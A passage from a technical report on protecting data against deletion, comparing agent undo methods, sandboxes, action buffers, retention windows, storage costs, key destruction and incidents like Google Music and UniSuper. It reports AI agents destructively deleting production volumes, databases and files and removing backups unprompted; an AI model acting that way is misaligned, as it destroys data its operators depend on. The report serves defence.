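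A selective undo would restore only the discount codes. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested the difference in 300 tasks. In each task, an agent made one change, a second, legitimate change followed, and the system had to undo the first while keeping the second. The second change affected either a different part of the system or another item in the same part.

| Method | Later change in a different part | Later change in the same part |
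|---|---|---|
| Restore a full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the values that the first change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 (53.0%) |
| Run a recovery program written by a language model | 243 of 300 (81.0%) | 131 of 300 (43.7%) |

The zeros follow from the design, since restoring a full snapshot always erases whatever came later. Of the other two methods, the written recovery programs did worse than saving the old values, and they succeeded in no case where the simpler method failed.

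This is a good reason not to rely on an agent to work out how to undo its own changes. In a separate set of 600 tasks, the model made 478 useful changes and wrote a recovery program for each. Of those programs, 197 (41%) failed when Sah and colleagues tested them from different starting states. Many failed because the model's set of recovery commands was too limited, and a larger set fixed most of them.

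The percentages are weak evidence about databases, however, because Sah and colleagues were restoring an agent's own settings, such as its prompts, tools and small files, about 1.2 kilobytes in all. Database rows usually have unique keys, so a recovery tool can often restore one row without changing others. Selective undo may therefore work more often in a table of orders than in a list of settings.

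*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to save data before an agent changes it, for databases that have no undo of their own. The agent sends its commands through a proxy, a program that sits between it and the database. For each command that changes data, the proxy saves the rows that will change, runs the command, and records the keys of any new rows. It does this in one transaction, so that all three steps succeed or none does. To undo the agent's work, the proxy goes through the commands in reverse order, restoring the old rows and removing the new ones. It rejects any command that it cannot reverse.

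Planarian combines this with checkpoints of local files and programs, so a rollback also removes, for example, a report describing database changes that the proxy has just undone. In tests on system and database administration, Planarian added 1% to 3% to task times.

The shop's customers don't place orders through the agent's proxy, so undoing the agent's commands wouldn't undo their orders. But Guo and colleagues guarantee a consistent result only if nobody else changes the data that the agent uses. Suppose the agent mistakenly raises the recorded stock of a bicycle lamp from 50 to 500 at 10:00. Customers buy 12 lamps in the next hour, which leaves 488 in the database. If the undo restores the saved value, the database shows 50 lamps when the shop has 38. Someone then has to subtract the 12 sales again, and the saved copy of the old row doesn't include them.

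### Giving the agent its own branch

The agent can instead work in a branch, a separate version of the database that begins with the same data. With copy-on-write, the branch shares its unchanged data with the original, so creating a branch needs little extra storage. Guo and colleagues name Neon and Dolt as databases that offer branches. If the agent deletes the discount codes in its branch, customers can keep using them in production.

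The branch dates from 10:00, so making it the production database when the agent's work is ready at 11:00 would lose the 180 orders, just as a full rollback would. Staff have to read the agent's commands and apply only the changes they want to the live database, because replaying every command would repeat the deletion.

A branch also protects production only if the agent cannot reach production. The PocketOS agent could reach it, although it was working in staging. The audit of the agent's credentials should therefore check whether the branch credential can delete the original database.

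### Holding actions until a check

Branches and checkpoints let the agent act and then discard the result if it is bad, but an email or a delete request to a cloud provider has to be checked before it is sent. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that does this for a whole task at once. The agent's file changes go into a shadow copy that the agent can read, and the real files stay untouched. Messages and requests to outside services wait in a buffer. At the end of the task, Cordon applies its rules to all the changes, messages and requests together, then either carries them all out or discards them all. It can also ask a person to approve a particular action.

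Chen and colleagues tested an agent on 45 tasks, each containing a harmful action. Without protection, the agent carried out all 45 actions. Imitations of existing defences, such as checks on each command or on outgoing text, stopped 14 and detected another five only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45 in time.

Nine of the tasks involved deleting many files. In one, a clean-up command affected only the folder where the agent had permission to work, so an ordinary sandbox would have allowed it. Cordon collected the deletions in the shadow copy and discarded them because their number exceeded a limit.

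The perfect score should be treated with some caution, because Chen and colleagues used the same rules to define violations and to detect them. It shows that the buffer works when a rule covers the dangerous action. A limit on the number of deletions would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which deleted a single volume. To stop it, the company would have needed a rule that held every delete request to its hosting provider until somebody approved it.

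Buffers also interfere with some kinds of work. If an agent has to book a delivery and then put the booking number on a label, it cannot finish the label while the booking waits in the buffer. The company then has to let the booking through early or split the task in two.

Once the buffer has released a request, Cordon can record it but cannot take it back. Cancelling a delivery, for example, is a new action, which the courier may refuse or charge for. Shah and Kathrotia make the same point about messages and forms on live websites.

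### Why built-in undo cannot replace backups

Rolling back to a checkpoint is faster and more precise than restoring a backup, since the checkpoint can date from a second before the mistake. A rollback is often enough to repair a project folder that an agent has messed up, which may tempt people to stop paying for backups of anything an agent works on.

The incidents described earlier suggest how much would remain unprotected. These entries are judgements about what would probably have happened.

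| Incident | Checkpoint of the agent's workspace | Buffer for risky actions |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's production volume | No help, because the volume was at Railway | Would have worked if an approver had recognised the volume |
| DataTalks.Club's course platform | Would have restored the Terraform files but not the database | Doubtful, since Grigorev had agreed to the command |
| The 48,000 deleted files | Would have worked only if it covered the real project as well as the test copy | A limit on deletions would probably have stopped it |
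| The website database that Prisma emptied | No help, because the database was at Supabase | Doubtful, unless a rule held every Prisma command |

In the DataTalks.Club case, rolling back the local files could have added to the confusion, because Terraform's restored state file would have listed a database and servers that no longer existed.

The checkpoints may also omit some data inside the workspace. AgentRewind leaves out files that hold secrets, and if the workspace is itself a Git repository, it doesn't restore the repository's history. Cordon's snapshots skip Git's folders to save time. Such a gap could have left the Git history unprotected in the case of the 48,000 files.

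AgentRewind keeps its checkpoints outside the workspace, but an agent running directly on a developer's laptop may have permission to delete files there too. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping approvals and logs in a store that the agent cannot modify, and checkpoints need the same protection.

Permission to roll back is risky because AgentRewind's rollback removes files created since the checkpoint, including, for example, a new contract a colleague has saved in the same folder. The system should save the current state before every rollback so that staff can reverse a mistaken one.

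Checkpoints also tend to be short-lived. DeltaBox discards those that the agent's search can no longer use, and Guo and colleagues note that agent software typically removes its sandbox when a task ends. If a gradual loss takes months to notice, the checkpoints will probably be gone by then. If the loss came from a clean-up job that an agent wrote for a database, checkpoints of the agent's workspace couldn't restore the deleted rows because they never contained them.

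An assessor can find the limits of a particular system in an hour, using throwaway data. The assessor has the agent delete an ordinary file, a file reached through a folder link, a Git repository and a row in a connected database, then rolls back and checks which return. The assessor should also ask the agent to find and delete the checkpoints.

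## Choosing how long to keep deleted data, and what it costs

If staff discover a mistake after an agent's checkpoints are gone, they have to rely on the staging area or backups. The recovery window has to be longer than the total time it takes to notice the deletion, decide what to do and stop the purge.

By this rule, a 48-hour window like Railway's can be too short over an ordinary weekend. Suppose an agent deletes a database volume at 18:00 on a Friday. The purge runs at 18:00 on Sunday, and the first employee opens the application at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours after the deletion and 15 hours after the purge. Railway's warning email would help only if somebody read it before the purge.

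A 72-hour window would leave nine hours on Monday to investigate and find someone with permission to restore the volume. It would still be too short for a long weekend, because the office would reopen on Tuesday, 87 hours after the deletion. Seven days would cover both cases.

### Time to notice and time to act

People notice a missing online shop within minutes, but a table used only for the annual tax return could be missing for eleven months before anyone notices. The retention period should therefore cover at least one full cycle of use. If staff open a payroll table once a month, its retention period needs to be longer than 31 days.

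A company can compare the dates of its past deletions with the dates when people asked for the data back. The slow cases matter more than the typical ones, because a retention window equal to the median delay would be too short for half the losses. The records probably understate the delays, since people may not report a loss they think nobody can reverse.

Deciding what to do takes time because a deletion often looks like another fault at first. Atlassian's staff took 67 minutes to connect the first customer's complaint to the script that had deleted the sites.

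Staff may also be unable to stop the purge once they understand the problem. In Google Cloud Storage, lengthening the window affects only files deleted after the change, so staff have to restore the earlier ones before their original window ends. If there are millions of files, the window also has to be long enough for the restore to finish.

### Google Music in 2012

Google Music stored songs that users had bought or uploaded. When a user deleted a song, Google's privacy policy required the company to remove it within a reasonable time, and an automated pipeline did this. By 2012 the service had grown so much that Google rewrote the pipeline to work faster. The new version first ran on 6 February and removed the records describing the songs. Nobody noticed a problem, so Google then let it remove the audio.

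On 6 March a user complained that the service was skipping tracks that used to play. Engineers suspected a streaming problem. The next day, one of them found that the deletion pipeline had removed the reference from a track's record to its audio. The team switched off the pipeline and wrote a program to measure the damage. On 8 March the results showed that the pipeline had wrongly removed about 600,000 audio references belonging to 21,000 users. Its first run had removed hundreds of thousands of tracks.

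The pipeline worked in stages, and the later stages worked correctly only if the earlier ones had finished. As the service grew, the earlier stages took longer, so a later stage sometimes started too soon and deleted the wrong songs. The rewrite made this much more common.

The table tests four windows against these dates, counting from the first run.

| Window | First tracks purged | When the user complained (6 March) | When Google had counted the damage (8 March) |
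|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 21 February | Too late | Too late |
| 30 days | 7 March | One day left | One day too late |
| 45 days | 22 March | 16 days left | 14 days left |
| 60 days | 6 April | 31 days left | 29 days left |

With a 15-day window, Google could have recovered only the tracks that the pipeline had deleted in about the last two weeks. A 30-day window would have been long enough for a user to notice the problem, but not for Google to measure it. To save the tracks deleted first, staff would have had to stop the purge on 7 March, before they knew how many were missing. Staff should pause all purges as soon as they suspect a loss, if the system allows it, and then investigate.

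These dates assume that the waiting period would have started when the pipeline deleted the audio. The pipeline's job was to carry out the final deletion, so a trash folder that it emptied would not have helped. The wrongly deleted songs had never been in anyone's trash.

### What the tapes recovered

Google kept backups of the audio on encrypted tapes offsite. On the afternoon of 8 March, the recovery team requested a first batch of nearly half a million tracks. The tape system could not handle such a large request, so engineers wrote software to split it into 5,475 restore jobs. The system then listed 5,337 tapes to fetch.

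Trucks brought the tapes to a data centre, where technicians loaded them by hand. Google's disaster exercises had shown that this was hundreds of times faster than using the tape libraries' robots. The company that stored the tapes had left out 1,862 of them, and 17 others were faulty, but Google could replace the data on the faulty ones using redundant data on other tapes. The Google Music team then spent two days dealing with an unrelated failure. On 13 March, a week after the complaint, users could again play all 436,223 tracks that Google had found on tape.

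About 161,000 tracks, more than a quarter of the total, were not on any backup tape because the pipeline had deleted them before Google backed them up. Most were purchased or promotional songs, which Google could replace from its store. Users had uploaded the rest themselves, so Google triggered those users' music software to upload the files again. This took more than a week, and it could work only for people who still had their own copies.

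A 45-day recovery window on the pipeline's deletions would have saved the 161,000 tracks along with the others, and the trucks would not have been needed. This is a good reason to pay for a recovery window even if the backups are reliable.

### Why many windows stop at 60 days

Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common periods for keeping soft-deleted data. It sees little reason to keep the data longer because, in its experience, people report or detect most hijacked accounts and data problems within 60 days.

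"The majority" could still leave out many of the slow losses that Google found hardest to recover. Google's experience also comes from services with enormous numbers of users, any of whom may complain. Few people read a company's folder of old contracts, so a deletion there could easily go unnoticed for longer. Sixty days is a reasonable upper limit for data that people use often, but rarely used data also needs backups that last much longer.

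Some computer break-ins go undetected for months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median intrusion investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Intruders using malware called BRICKSTORM remained undetected for nearly 400 days. Mandiant (2026) links the overall rise to attackers who hide for longer, often in network equipment that security tools don't usually monitor.

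These figures measure the time from a break-in to its discovery, which can be very different from the time it takes to discover a deletion. An extortion gang might spend two weeks inside a network and delete the backups in the last hour, and the victim would notice almost immediately. The figures are more useful for deciding how old the oldest backup should be, since a company may need a copy from before the intruder arrived. A company that kept backups for 90 days would have no such copy in more than half of the espionage cases.

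It would also have to work out which copies were clean. Kutscher warns that companies that keep logs for the standard 90 days cannot see how a BRICKSTORM intruder first got in. Logs should therefore be kept at least as long as the oldest backup, in storage where nobody can delete them with the ordinary credentials.

Keeping deleted data for a week may not be enough, even though people noticed most of the agent incidents described earlier within minutes or hours. People notice sudden, total losses quickly, and those losses are also the most likely to make the news. If an agent writes a clean-up job that deletes a few rows it shouldn't each night, the loss could take as long to discover as Google's did.

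### Keeping fewer copies as they get older

Keeping every hourly backup for a year would produce 8,760 copies, and few people would ever need to know what a database contained at a particular hour months earlier. A tiered schedule keeps frequent copies for a short time and occasional copies for a long time. Google describes one with local snapshots taken several hours apart and kept for a few days, and cheaper copies made every two days and kept longer.

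A smaller company might keep hourly copies for two days, daily copies for 30 days and monthly copies for a year. That makes 48 hourly, 30 daily and 12 monthly copies, or 90 in all. Suppose an agent deletes a table of suppliers at 14:30 on 10 March.

| When someone notices | Best remaining copy | Changes lost |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00 the same day | 14:00 on 10 March | Half an hour |
| 28 March | 02:00 on 10 March | 12.5 hours |
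| August | 02:00 on 1 March | More than nine days |

With this schedule, the company can therefore lose more data when it discovers a deletion late. This may be fine for a list of suppliers, because few entries change in nine days. For payments, the company may prefer to keep daily copies for longer.

Data that exists only briefly may never be included in a monthly copy. If a customer places an order on 3 March and a faulty script deletes it on 20 March, no monthly copy contains it. The daily copies do, but the last of them expires in April. The recovery window has the same limit, so anything that must be kept for a year should be archived soon after it is created.

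Many systems save space by storing only the changes since the previous backup, but a long series of these backups is fragile. Google gives the example of a full backup made three years ago, followed by daily backups of changes. Restoring the latest state would require loading more than 1,000 backups in order, and each might fail. Making a new full backup every month or so keeps the series short.

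### How much storage a window needs

The extra storage needed is the data deleted or overwritten each day multiplied by the window in days. A company with 10 TB of live data might delete or overwrite 0.2 TB (2%) a day. The table uses an illustrative price of $0.02 per GB per month, with 1 TB equal to 1,000 GB.

| Window | Extra storage | Increase in stored data | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
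| 7 days | 1.4 TB | 14% | $336 |
| 30 days | 6 TB | 60% | $1,440 |
| 60 days | 12 TB | 120% | $2,880 |

Noer and Roth use the same method for Google Cloud Storage. In their example, a customer stores 1,000,000 GB and deletes 100,000 GB a month. Keeping the deleted data for seven days adds $459.96, or 2.3%, to the month's bill. The increase is far higher in the table's example because that company replaces about 60% of its data in a month, while Noer and Roth's customer deletes 10%. A company's rate of deletion matters more than its total storage, so it should measure that rate before choosing a window. Google provides a measurement of deleted bytes that works even when soft deletion is off.

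Scheduled deletions also add to the cost of soft deletion. If a rule deletes old log files after 90 days, Google Cloud Storage by default keeps them for another seven days and charges for them at the rate for the storage class they were in.

The storage needed for backups that save only changes can be calculated in a similar way, and the monthly copies can take up the most space. If the company changes a different 0.2 TB every day, each monthly copy contains up to 6 TB of new data, and twelve copies need up to 72 TB. If the same 0.2 TB changes every day, twelve copies need only 2.4 TB. A two- or three-month trial would show which estimate is closer.

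### Temporary files need their own rule

Temporary files can make a sensible window look too expensive. Suppose a nightly analysis creates 1 TB of working files and deletes them the same day. With a 30-day window, the company would be storing 30 TB of deleted working files. That would cost $7,200 a year at the illustrative price, five times as much as protecting the company's real data for the same period.

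Noer and Roth describe a program that deletes a file after an hour. With a seven-day window, the customer pays for 169 hours of storage instead of one. Google Cloud recommends keeping temporary files in separate buckets with soft deletion turned off. Azure allows windows as short as one day, so the company could keep the 1 TB of working files for a day after deletion for about $240 a year. Staff could then at least reverse a mistake they noticed immediately.

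Anything valuable that an agent or a colleague saves in a separate bucket for temporary files has little or no protection, so somebody should look through the bucket from time to time. A file counts as temporary if a program can easily create it again, which is often not true of the final results of an analysis.

Some programs delete data as a side effect of other operations. If a program renames a file by copying it and deleting the original, the customer pays to store both the copy and the deleted original until the retention window ends. Google Cloud advises using its move command instead, which renames the file directly.

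Instaclustr, a company that runs databases, turned off soft deletion for its customers' backup buckets on Google Cloud. It already kept most backups for seven days before they expired, and soft deletion would have kept each expired backup for seven more, roughly doubling the storage. Turning it off is a reasonable way to save storage if backups only expire on schedule. However, the customers also lost protection against someone deleting a backup too early.

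Noer and Roth suggest that large organisations find the buckets where soft deletion would add more than a set percentage to the bill, such as 20%, and turn it off there. This saves money quickly, but the increase depends on how fast the data changes and the length of the retention window, not on how important the data is. In a 10 TB bucket where 2% of the data changes each day, a seven-day window adds 14%, so soft deletion would stay on, but a 14-day window adds 28%, so it would be turned off even if the bucket held customers' contracts. The percentage is useful for choosing which buckets to examine, but someone who knows the data should decide whether to turn soft deletion off, rather than an agent told to reduce the storage bill.

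### When the window pays for itself

Suppose losing the data would cost the company $100,000, and a 30-day window would prevent the whole loss. The window costs $1,440 a year. Dividing that by the loss prevented gives 1.44%, so the window pays for itself if the chance of such a loss is above 1.44% a year, or about once in 69 years.

Existing backups reduce the possible loss. If the company could restore everything except the last day's orders, a deletion might cost only $20,000, and the chance of one would have to exceed 7.2% a year to justify the expense. Noer and Roth similarly advise customers to consider what other protection they have. They also suggest comparing the cost of soft deletion with the whole cloud bill, which makes it look smaller. Google earns money from the extra storage, so a customer has reason to compare the cost with a possible loss as well.

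When comparing two windows, the company should count only the extra losses that the longer one would prevent. Each extra day costs the same $48 a year in this example, but people discover most sudden deletions early. Extending the window from 30 to 60 days costs another $1,440 a year, which pays only if the yearly chance of a $100,000 loss that someone discovers between day 30 and day 60 is above 1.44%. This seems unlikely for a busy online shop, but it may well be true for accounts that staff check every quarter.

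Nobody can state the yearly chance of a serious deletion precisely, because the available measurements of agents' deletions don't apply to everyday work. But for a company whose agents can reach production data every day, one serious deletion in 69 years probably would not be surprising.

### Current prices

The illustrative price is close to what customers pay now. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage in a single region at $0.000027397 per GiB per hour, or $0.02 per GiB per month. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB, but the calculations here treat them as equal.) Finout, which sells software for managing cloud costs, lists prices for May 2026 in its *Cloud storage pricing comparison*.

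| Storage | Price per GB a month | 6 TB for a year | Break-even chance of a $100,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, hot tier | $0.018 | $1,296 | 1.30% |
| Google Cloud, one region | $0.020 | $1,440 | 1.44% |
| Amazon S3, standard | $0.023 | $1,656 | 1.66% |
| Google Cloud, multi-region | $0.026 | $1,872 | 1.87% |

Storage hardware has become much more expensive. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported in September that both solid-state and hard drives had doubled in price because of demand from AI data centres. *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026) reported in November that NetApp, which makes storage systems for companies, had raised prices for its hard-drive products by up to 40%. Wasabi, a cloud storage provider, raised its price to $7.99 per TB a month on 1 July 2026 and blamed higher costs. The new price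 is still well below those in the table.

If the price of standard cloud storage doubled too, the 30-day window would cost $2,880 a year and the break-even chance would rise to 2.88%. That increase would seldom change the decision for important data, because a company's estimate of the chance could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. For temporary files, where the window protects almost nothing, a higher price is a good reason to shorten it.

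### Minimum storage charges

Cloud providers offer cheaper storage classes for data that customers rarely read, but they charge for a minimum period, so a customer who deletes a file early still pays for the remaining days. *The Fine Print*, by Backblaze, a storage provider that competes with the large clouds, explains that the minimum period stops customers from using the cheaper classes for short-term storage. Backblaze raised its prices in 2026 but did not introduce minimum periods.

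Google's minimum storage periods are 30 days for Nearline, 90 for Coldline and 365 for Archive. The table gives the total charge for keeping 1,000 GiB in each class at single-region prices, excluding fees for reading the data.

| Time kept | Standard | Nearline | Coldline | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $4.60 | $9.86 | $11.84 | $14.40 |
| 30 days | $19.73 | $9.86 | $11.84 | $14.40 |
| 90 days | $59.18 | $29.59 | $11.84 | $14.40 |
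| 365 days | $240.00 | $120.00 | $48.00 | $14.40 |

Archive has the lowest monthly price but is the most expensive storage class for a backup kept for a week. In a tiered schedule, hourly copies therefore belong in Standard, daily copies kept for 30 days in Nearline, and monthly copies kept for a year in Archive.

AWS's *Amazon S3* pricing page lists minimum storage periods of 30, 90 or 180 days, depending on the storage class. Overwriting a file or moving it to another class before the period ends incurs the same charge as deleting it early. If a nightly job replaces yesterday's backup in a class with a 90-day minimum, the company pays for 90 days of storage for each night's file, although it keeps each file for only one day.

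On Google Cloud, time in the soft-deleted state reduces the charge for early deletion, so customers don't pay for the same days twice. In Google Cloud's example, which doesn't account for soft deletion, a customer deletes 1,000 GB of Coldline data after 60 days and pays for 90 days of storage.

Small files can also cost more to store than their size suggests. Microsoft charges for at least 128 KiB per file in Azure's cool, cold and archive tiers, according to *Azure Storage Gets Minimum Billing Size* (DeMichillie, 2026). The rule has applied to new accounts since July 2026 and will apply to all accounts from July 2027. Ten million files of 4 KiB each take up about 38 GiB, but Microsoft would charge for about 1,221 GiB. In the cool tier, that raises the monthly cost from around 38 cents to about $12. Packing small files into one large file before storing them avoids the extra charge, but staff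 then have to fetch the whole large file to restore one of them.

Restoring data from the cheaper storage classes costs money too. Google charges $0.01 per GiB to read from Nearline, $0.02 from Coldline and $0.05 from Archive, so reading 10 TB from Archive costs about $500. Sending it from Google's network to another company could add around $1,200. These sums are small compared with a $100,000 loss, but the person on duty at night should have the authority to spend them.

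Google doesn't charge a reading fee for restoring soft-deleted files, but it puts every restored file into Standard storage, whatever class it was in before. After a restore, 10 TB that cost $12 a month in Archive costs $200 a month until somebody moves it back. Google also keeps charging the old price for the soft-deleted originals until the soft-delete window ends.

### Locking the wrong data for a year

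A lock that nobody can lift is stricter than a minimum charge, which costs money but still lets the customer delete the data. If someone locks a 10 TB copy for a year by mistake, the company pays $2,400 at $0.02 per GB a month. Most companies could absorb that, but the cost grows quickly if the same lock applies to every new file.

If an administrator, or an agent with an administrator's credential, sets a one-year lock on the bucket that receives 1 TB of temporary files a day, the nightly job can no longer delete them. Each day then adds 1 TB that the company must keep for a year, which costs $240.

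| When someone corrects the rule | Data already locked | Total cost of keeping it for a year |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | 1 TB | $240 |
| After 7 days | 7 TB | $1,680 |
| After 30 days | 30 TB | $7,200 |
| After a year | 365 TB | $87,600 |

Correcting the rule stops it from locking new files, but files that are already locked stay locked. On Google Cloud, soft deletion adds its own retention period after the lock ends, so under the default setting the customer pays for at least 372 days of storage.

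Most of this cost comes from noticing the problem late, and a monthly bill could arrive after the company has committed to paying $7,200. Staff should check the amount of stored data the day after they set a lock and again a week later. In a bucket of temporary files, that amount should stay roughly level, so steady growth of 1 TB a day would be easy to see.

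## Closing the operations that skip the waiting period

A recovery window protects only data that enters the staging area. The delete command in Railway's API used to bypass that area. Other operations also bypass it, including some whose names don't suggest deletion, such as saving a file, changing a retention setting or cancelling a subscription. A company that pays for a 30-day window can still lose data through any of these operations.

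### Overwriting instead of deleting

Suppose a nightly script exports customer records to `customers.csv`. An agent makes a mistake while editing the script, and that night the script overwrites the good file with an empty one. The good file never reaches the trash folder. A monitor that counts files would miss the loss, but one that compares each file's size with the previous day's would catch it.

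In S3, versioning closes this gap by keeping the old file when a new upload has the same name. Versioning is off until a customer turns it on for a bucket, according to AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning*. Google Cloud's soft deletion covers overwritten files as well as deleted ones, so under its default settings a customer would have seven days to recover `customers.csv`.

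Anyone with the right permission can suspend versioning in S3. Existing versions stay at first, but an ordinary delete command can then remove any version whose ID is "null", according to AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets*. Files uploaded before the customer first turned on versioning have that ID, so a bucket's oldest files may be the easiest to lose. An assessor should check that versioning is on now, because old versions show only that it was on at some point.

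S3 charges for every version as a complete file. If a script rewrites a 1 GB report every hour, the old versions take up 720 GB after 30 days and cost about $17 a month at S3's standard price. An expiry rule that removes old versions after 30 days stops the cost from growing.

File versions don't help with single database rows. A database can use a trigger, a small program that runs on every change, to copy the old row to a history table. The agent's account should not be able to edit or empty that table.

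### Shortening a retention period

Expiry rules control costs, but changing one can destroy data. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its storage bill, and the agent sets S3 to keep old versions for one day instead of 30. S3 applies the new rule to existing versions too, so it soon deletes about four weeks of them. The agent's log shows a settings change but no delete command. The first visible sign is probably a sudden drop in stored data, when the versions are already gone.

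The same change is less harmful in Google Cloud's soft deletion, because it affects only later deletions. Expiry rules there also soft-delete files first and cannot purge files that are already soft-deleted. However, a new setting can take 30 seconds to take effect, so an agent that turns on soft deletion and starts a clean-up in the same script could permanently delete the first files. At the speed of the 48,000-file deletion, it could delete about 14,000 files in that time.

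Retention settings should therefore belong to a role that agents don't have. Google Cloud's *Set and manage soft delete policies* lists `storage.buckets.update` as the permission needed to change a bucket's soft-delete window. An agent that only reads and writes files doesn't need it. For Azure backups, the second administrator's approval can also cover policy changes that shorten retention or make backups less frequent. A new Resource Guard includes these changes by default. Customers can also make it impossible to turn off soft deletion for a backup vault, with a retention window of 14 to 180 days.

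A separate role doesn't help if an agent or thief gets that role's credential, so the change itself should also have to wait. AWS's *Lock a Recycle Bin retention rule* describes how this works for deleted disks and snapshots:

1. An administrator locks the retention rule and chooses an unlock delay of 7 to 30 days.
2. To change the rule later, someone first has to unlock it.
3. The rule stays in force, unchanged, until the delay ends. During that time, an administrator can lock it again, which resets the delay.
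4. Only after the full delay can anyone shorten the retention period or delete the rule.

With a 14-day delay, someone who unlocks the rule on 1 June cannot change it before 15 June. The delay helps only if somebody notices the unlocking, so AWS recommends automatic notifications whenever the lock changes. It also recommends a delay longer than the company needs to detect and respond to a break-in.

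Customers cannot lock a rule that exempts some resources by their tags (labels). In one AWS example, a rule saves money by exempting snapshots tagged "Temp: Yes". An agent that puts this tag on the wrong snapshot removes that snapshot's protection. A company can avoid this by keeping temporary snapshots in a separate account and locking a rule without exemptions in the main account.

The defaults for new storage need checking too. Google Cloud's *Disable soft delete* describes a tag that turns off soft deletion by default for an organisation's new buckets. Testing an existing bucket wouldn't reveal this, so an assessor should also create a new one and check its settings.

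### Emptying the trash to free space

When a disk is full, people and agents have a good reason to empty the trash, because somebody has already deleted everything in it. In the tests by Kaya and colleagues, agents short of disk space removed an unused backup, and a trash folder looks even more disposable. Deleted data disappearing before its purge date is a sign that the trash is being emptied early.

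Only a scheduled job should be able to purge data, and it should reject any item whose waiting period hasn't ended. In S3, deleting a particular version requires a different permission from an ordinary deletion, so an agent that tidies up files needs only the permission for ordinary deletions. It also helps to have an alarm that goes off well before the disk is full and to give the agent a folder of files that it can safely delete.

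An agent could easily skip the waiting period to avoid a month's charges. When a customer shuts down a Google Cloud project that contains Oracle databases, Google keeps charging for them during the recovery period. Google Cloud's *Shut down and restore a project with Oracle resources* explains that customers can stop the charges by deleting the databases first, but nobody can then recover them.

### Destroying an encryption key

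A company may need the encryption key for its old backups only when it restores one, so a script that deletes keys unused for 90 days could make all those backups unreadable. The large cloud providers therefore make customers wait before they can destroy a key.

| Service | Default wait | Possible waits | Who chooses the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Key Management Service | 30 days | 7 to 30 days | Whoever schedules the deletion |
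| Google Cloud Key Management Service | 30 days | 1 to 120 days, or from zero for keys that accept only imported material | Whoever creates the key |
| Azure Key Vault | 90 days | 7 to 90 days | Whoever creates the vault |

These figures come from AWS, Google Cloud's *Key version states* and Microsoft. An agent that deletes a key on AWS can choose the seven-day minimum itself. On Google Cloud and Azure, nobody can shorten the wait later, but on Azure someone with the purge permission can skip it unless purge protection is on. According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection*, nobody, including Microsoft, can override or turn off that protection once it is on.

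All three services block use of the key as soon as the wait begins, which should expose a mistake. AWS suggests an alarm that goes off when a program tries to use the key. But many programs use the main key only to unlock a second key, called a data key, which they use from then on. A database server could run for two months without needing the main key again. The 30-day wait would pass without an error, and the server would fail at its next restart.

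Disabling the key before destroying it is safer, since anyone with permission can turn it back on. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* recommends watching the logs for failed requests while the key is disabled. If a quarterly process uses the key, the key should stay disabled until that process has run successfully. The company should also restart the servers that might depend on the key and try to restore an old backup. Google warns that destroying a key can sometimes cause the resources encrypted with it to be deleted.

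Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction* describes two settings that enforce this advice across an organisation. One sets a minimum wait of between 7 and 120 days for new keys. The other requires a key to be disabled before it can be scheduled for destruction. If one role can disable keys and another can destroy them, neither can destroy a working key alone.

Some applications store their own encryption key as a secret, alongside their passwords. Google Cloud can delay the destruction of secrets and notify staff when someone schedules it, but customers have to set this up.

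### Deleting the project or account around the data

A deleted project's contents may disappear before the project does. According to *Delete and restore projects*, Google Cloud gives owners 30 days to restore a project, but its files in Cloud Storage may be gone after seven days. In *Cloud storage bucket recovery after deleting a project*, Arine describes deleting a project that seemed unused. Two weeks later, the team found that it had been supplying pictures to a website. They restored the project and its billing account, but the bucket of pictures did not come back.

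A deleted project can be fully recovered only until the shortest recovery window for anything important inside it ends. Google emails the person who requested the deletion and the project's technical contacts. If an agent made the request with its own account, the email to the requester may reach nobody, so the company should list a shared mailbox as a technical contact. A lien on the project blocks the deletion, and a backup in another project would survive it.

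On AWS, a standalone account is fairly safe from agents because only the root user can close it, and only through the website. However, according to AWS, an organisation's administrators can close its member accounts with a single command. AWS limits closures to 10% of member accounts in 30 days but always allows at least ten, so the limit doesn't protect a small company. No agent should have a credential for the organisation's management account, because it could close both the production account and the separate backup account.

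A company has 90 days to reopen a closed AWS account, but it must pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure. AWS may also suspend the company's domain names after about five days and delete some of them within the following 30 days. Microsoft waits 30 to 90 days before destroying a cancelled Azure subscription's data, but a customer can delete the subscription after seven days, according to Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription*.

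An account can also lapse when a payment card expires or an agent disconnects billing to stop unexpected charges. Google Cloud then shuts down the paid services and may permanently remove some resources. The warnings often go to whoever opened the account, who may have left the company. A second payment method and a shared billing mailbox prevent most of these lapses. The backup account should have its own payment method, so that one failed card cannot stop both accounts.

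### UniSuper: a private cloud with an end date

In May 2024 UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, lost a large part of its computer systems although nobody had asked to delete them. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss to a setting that Google staff had left blank more than a year earlier.

UniSuper ran some of its systems in a private cloud, a group of virtual machines and networks on Google Cloud VMware Engine. Google's operators set it up in early 2023 with an internal tool because UniSuper needed capacity in particular places. They left one field blank, so the tool applied a fixed term of one year, a default nobody knew about. After the term ended, Google's system deleted the private cloud automatically. Google normally notifies customers before deletions they have requested, but UniSuper had not requested this one,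 so the system sent no warning.

Railway's code had a similar weakness, since a missing value there led to immediate deletion.

According to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted*, the fund lost both its primary and secondary systems. Its private cloud covered two zones (separate groups of data-centre equipment), which could have helped if one zone had failed, but the deletion removed it from both.

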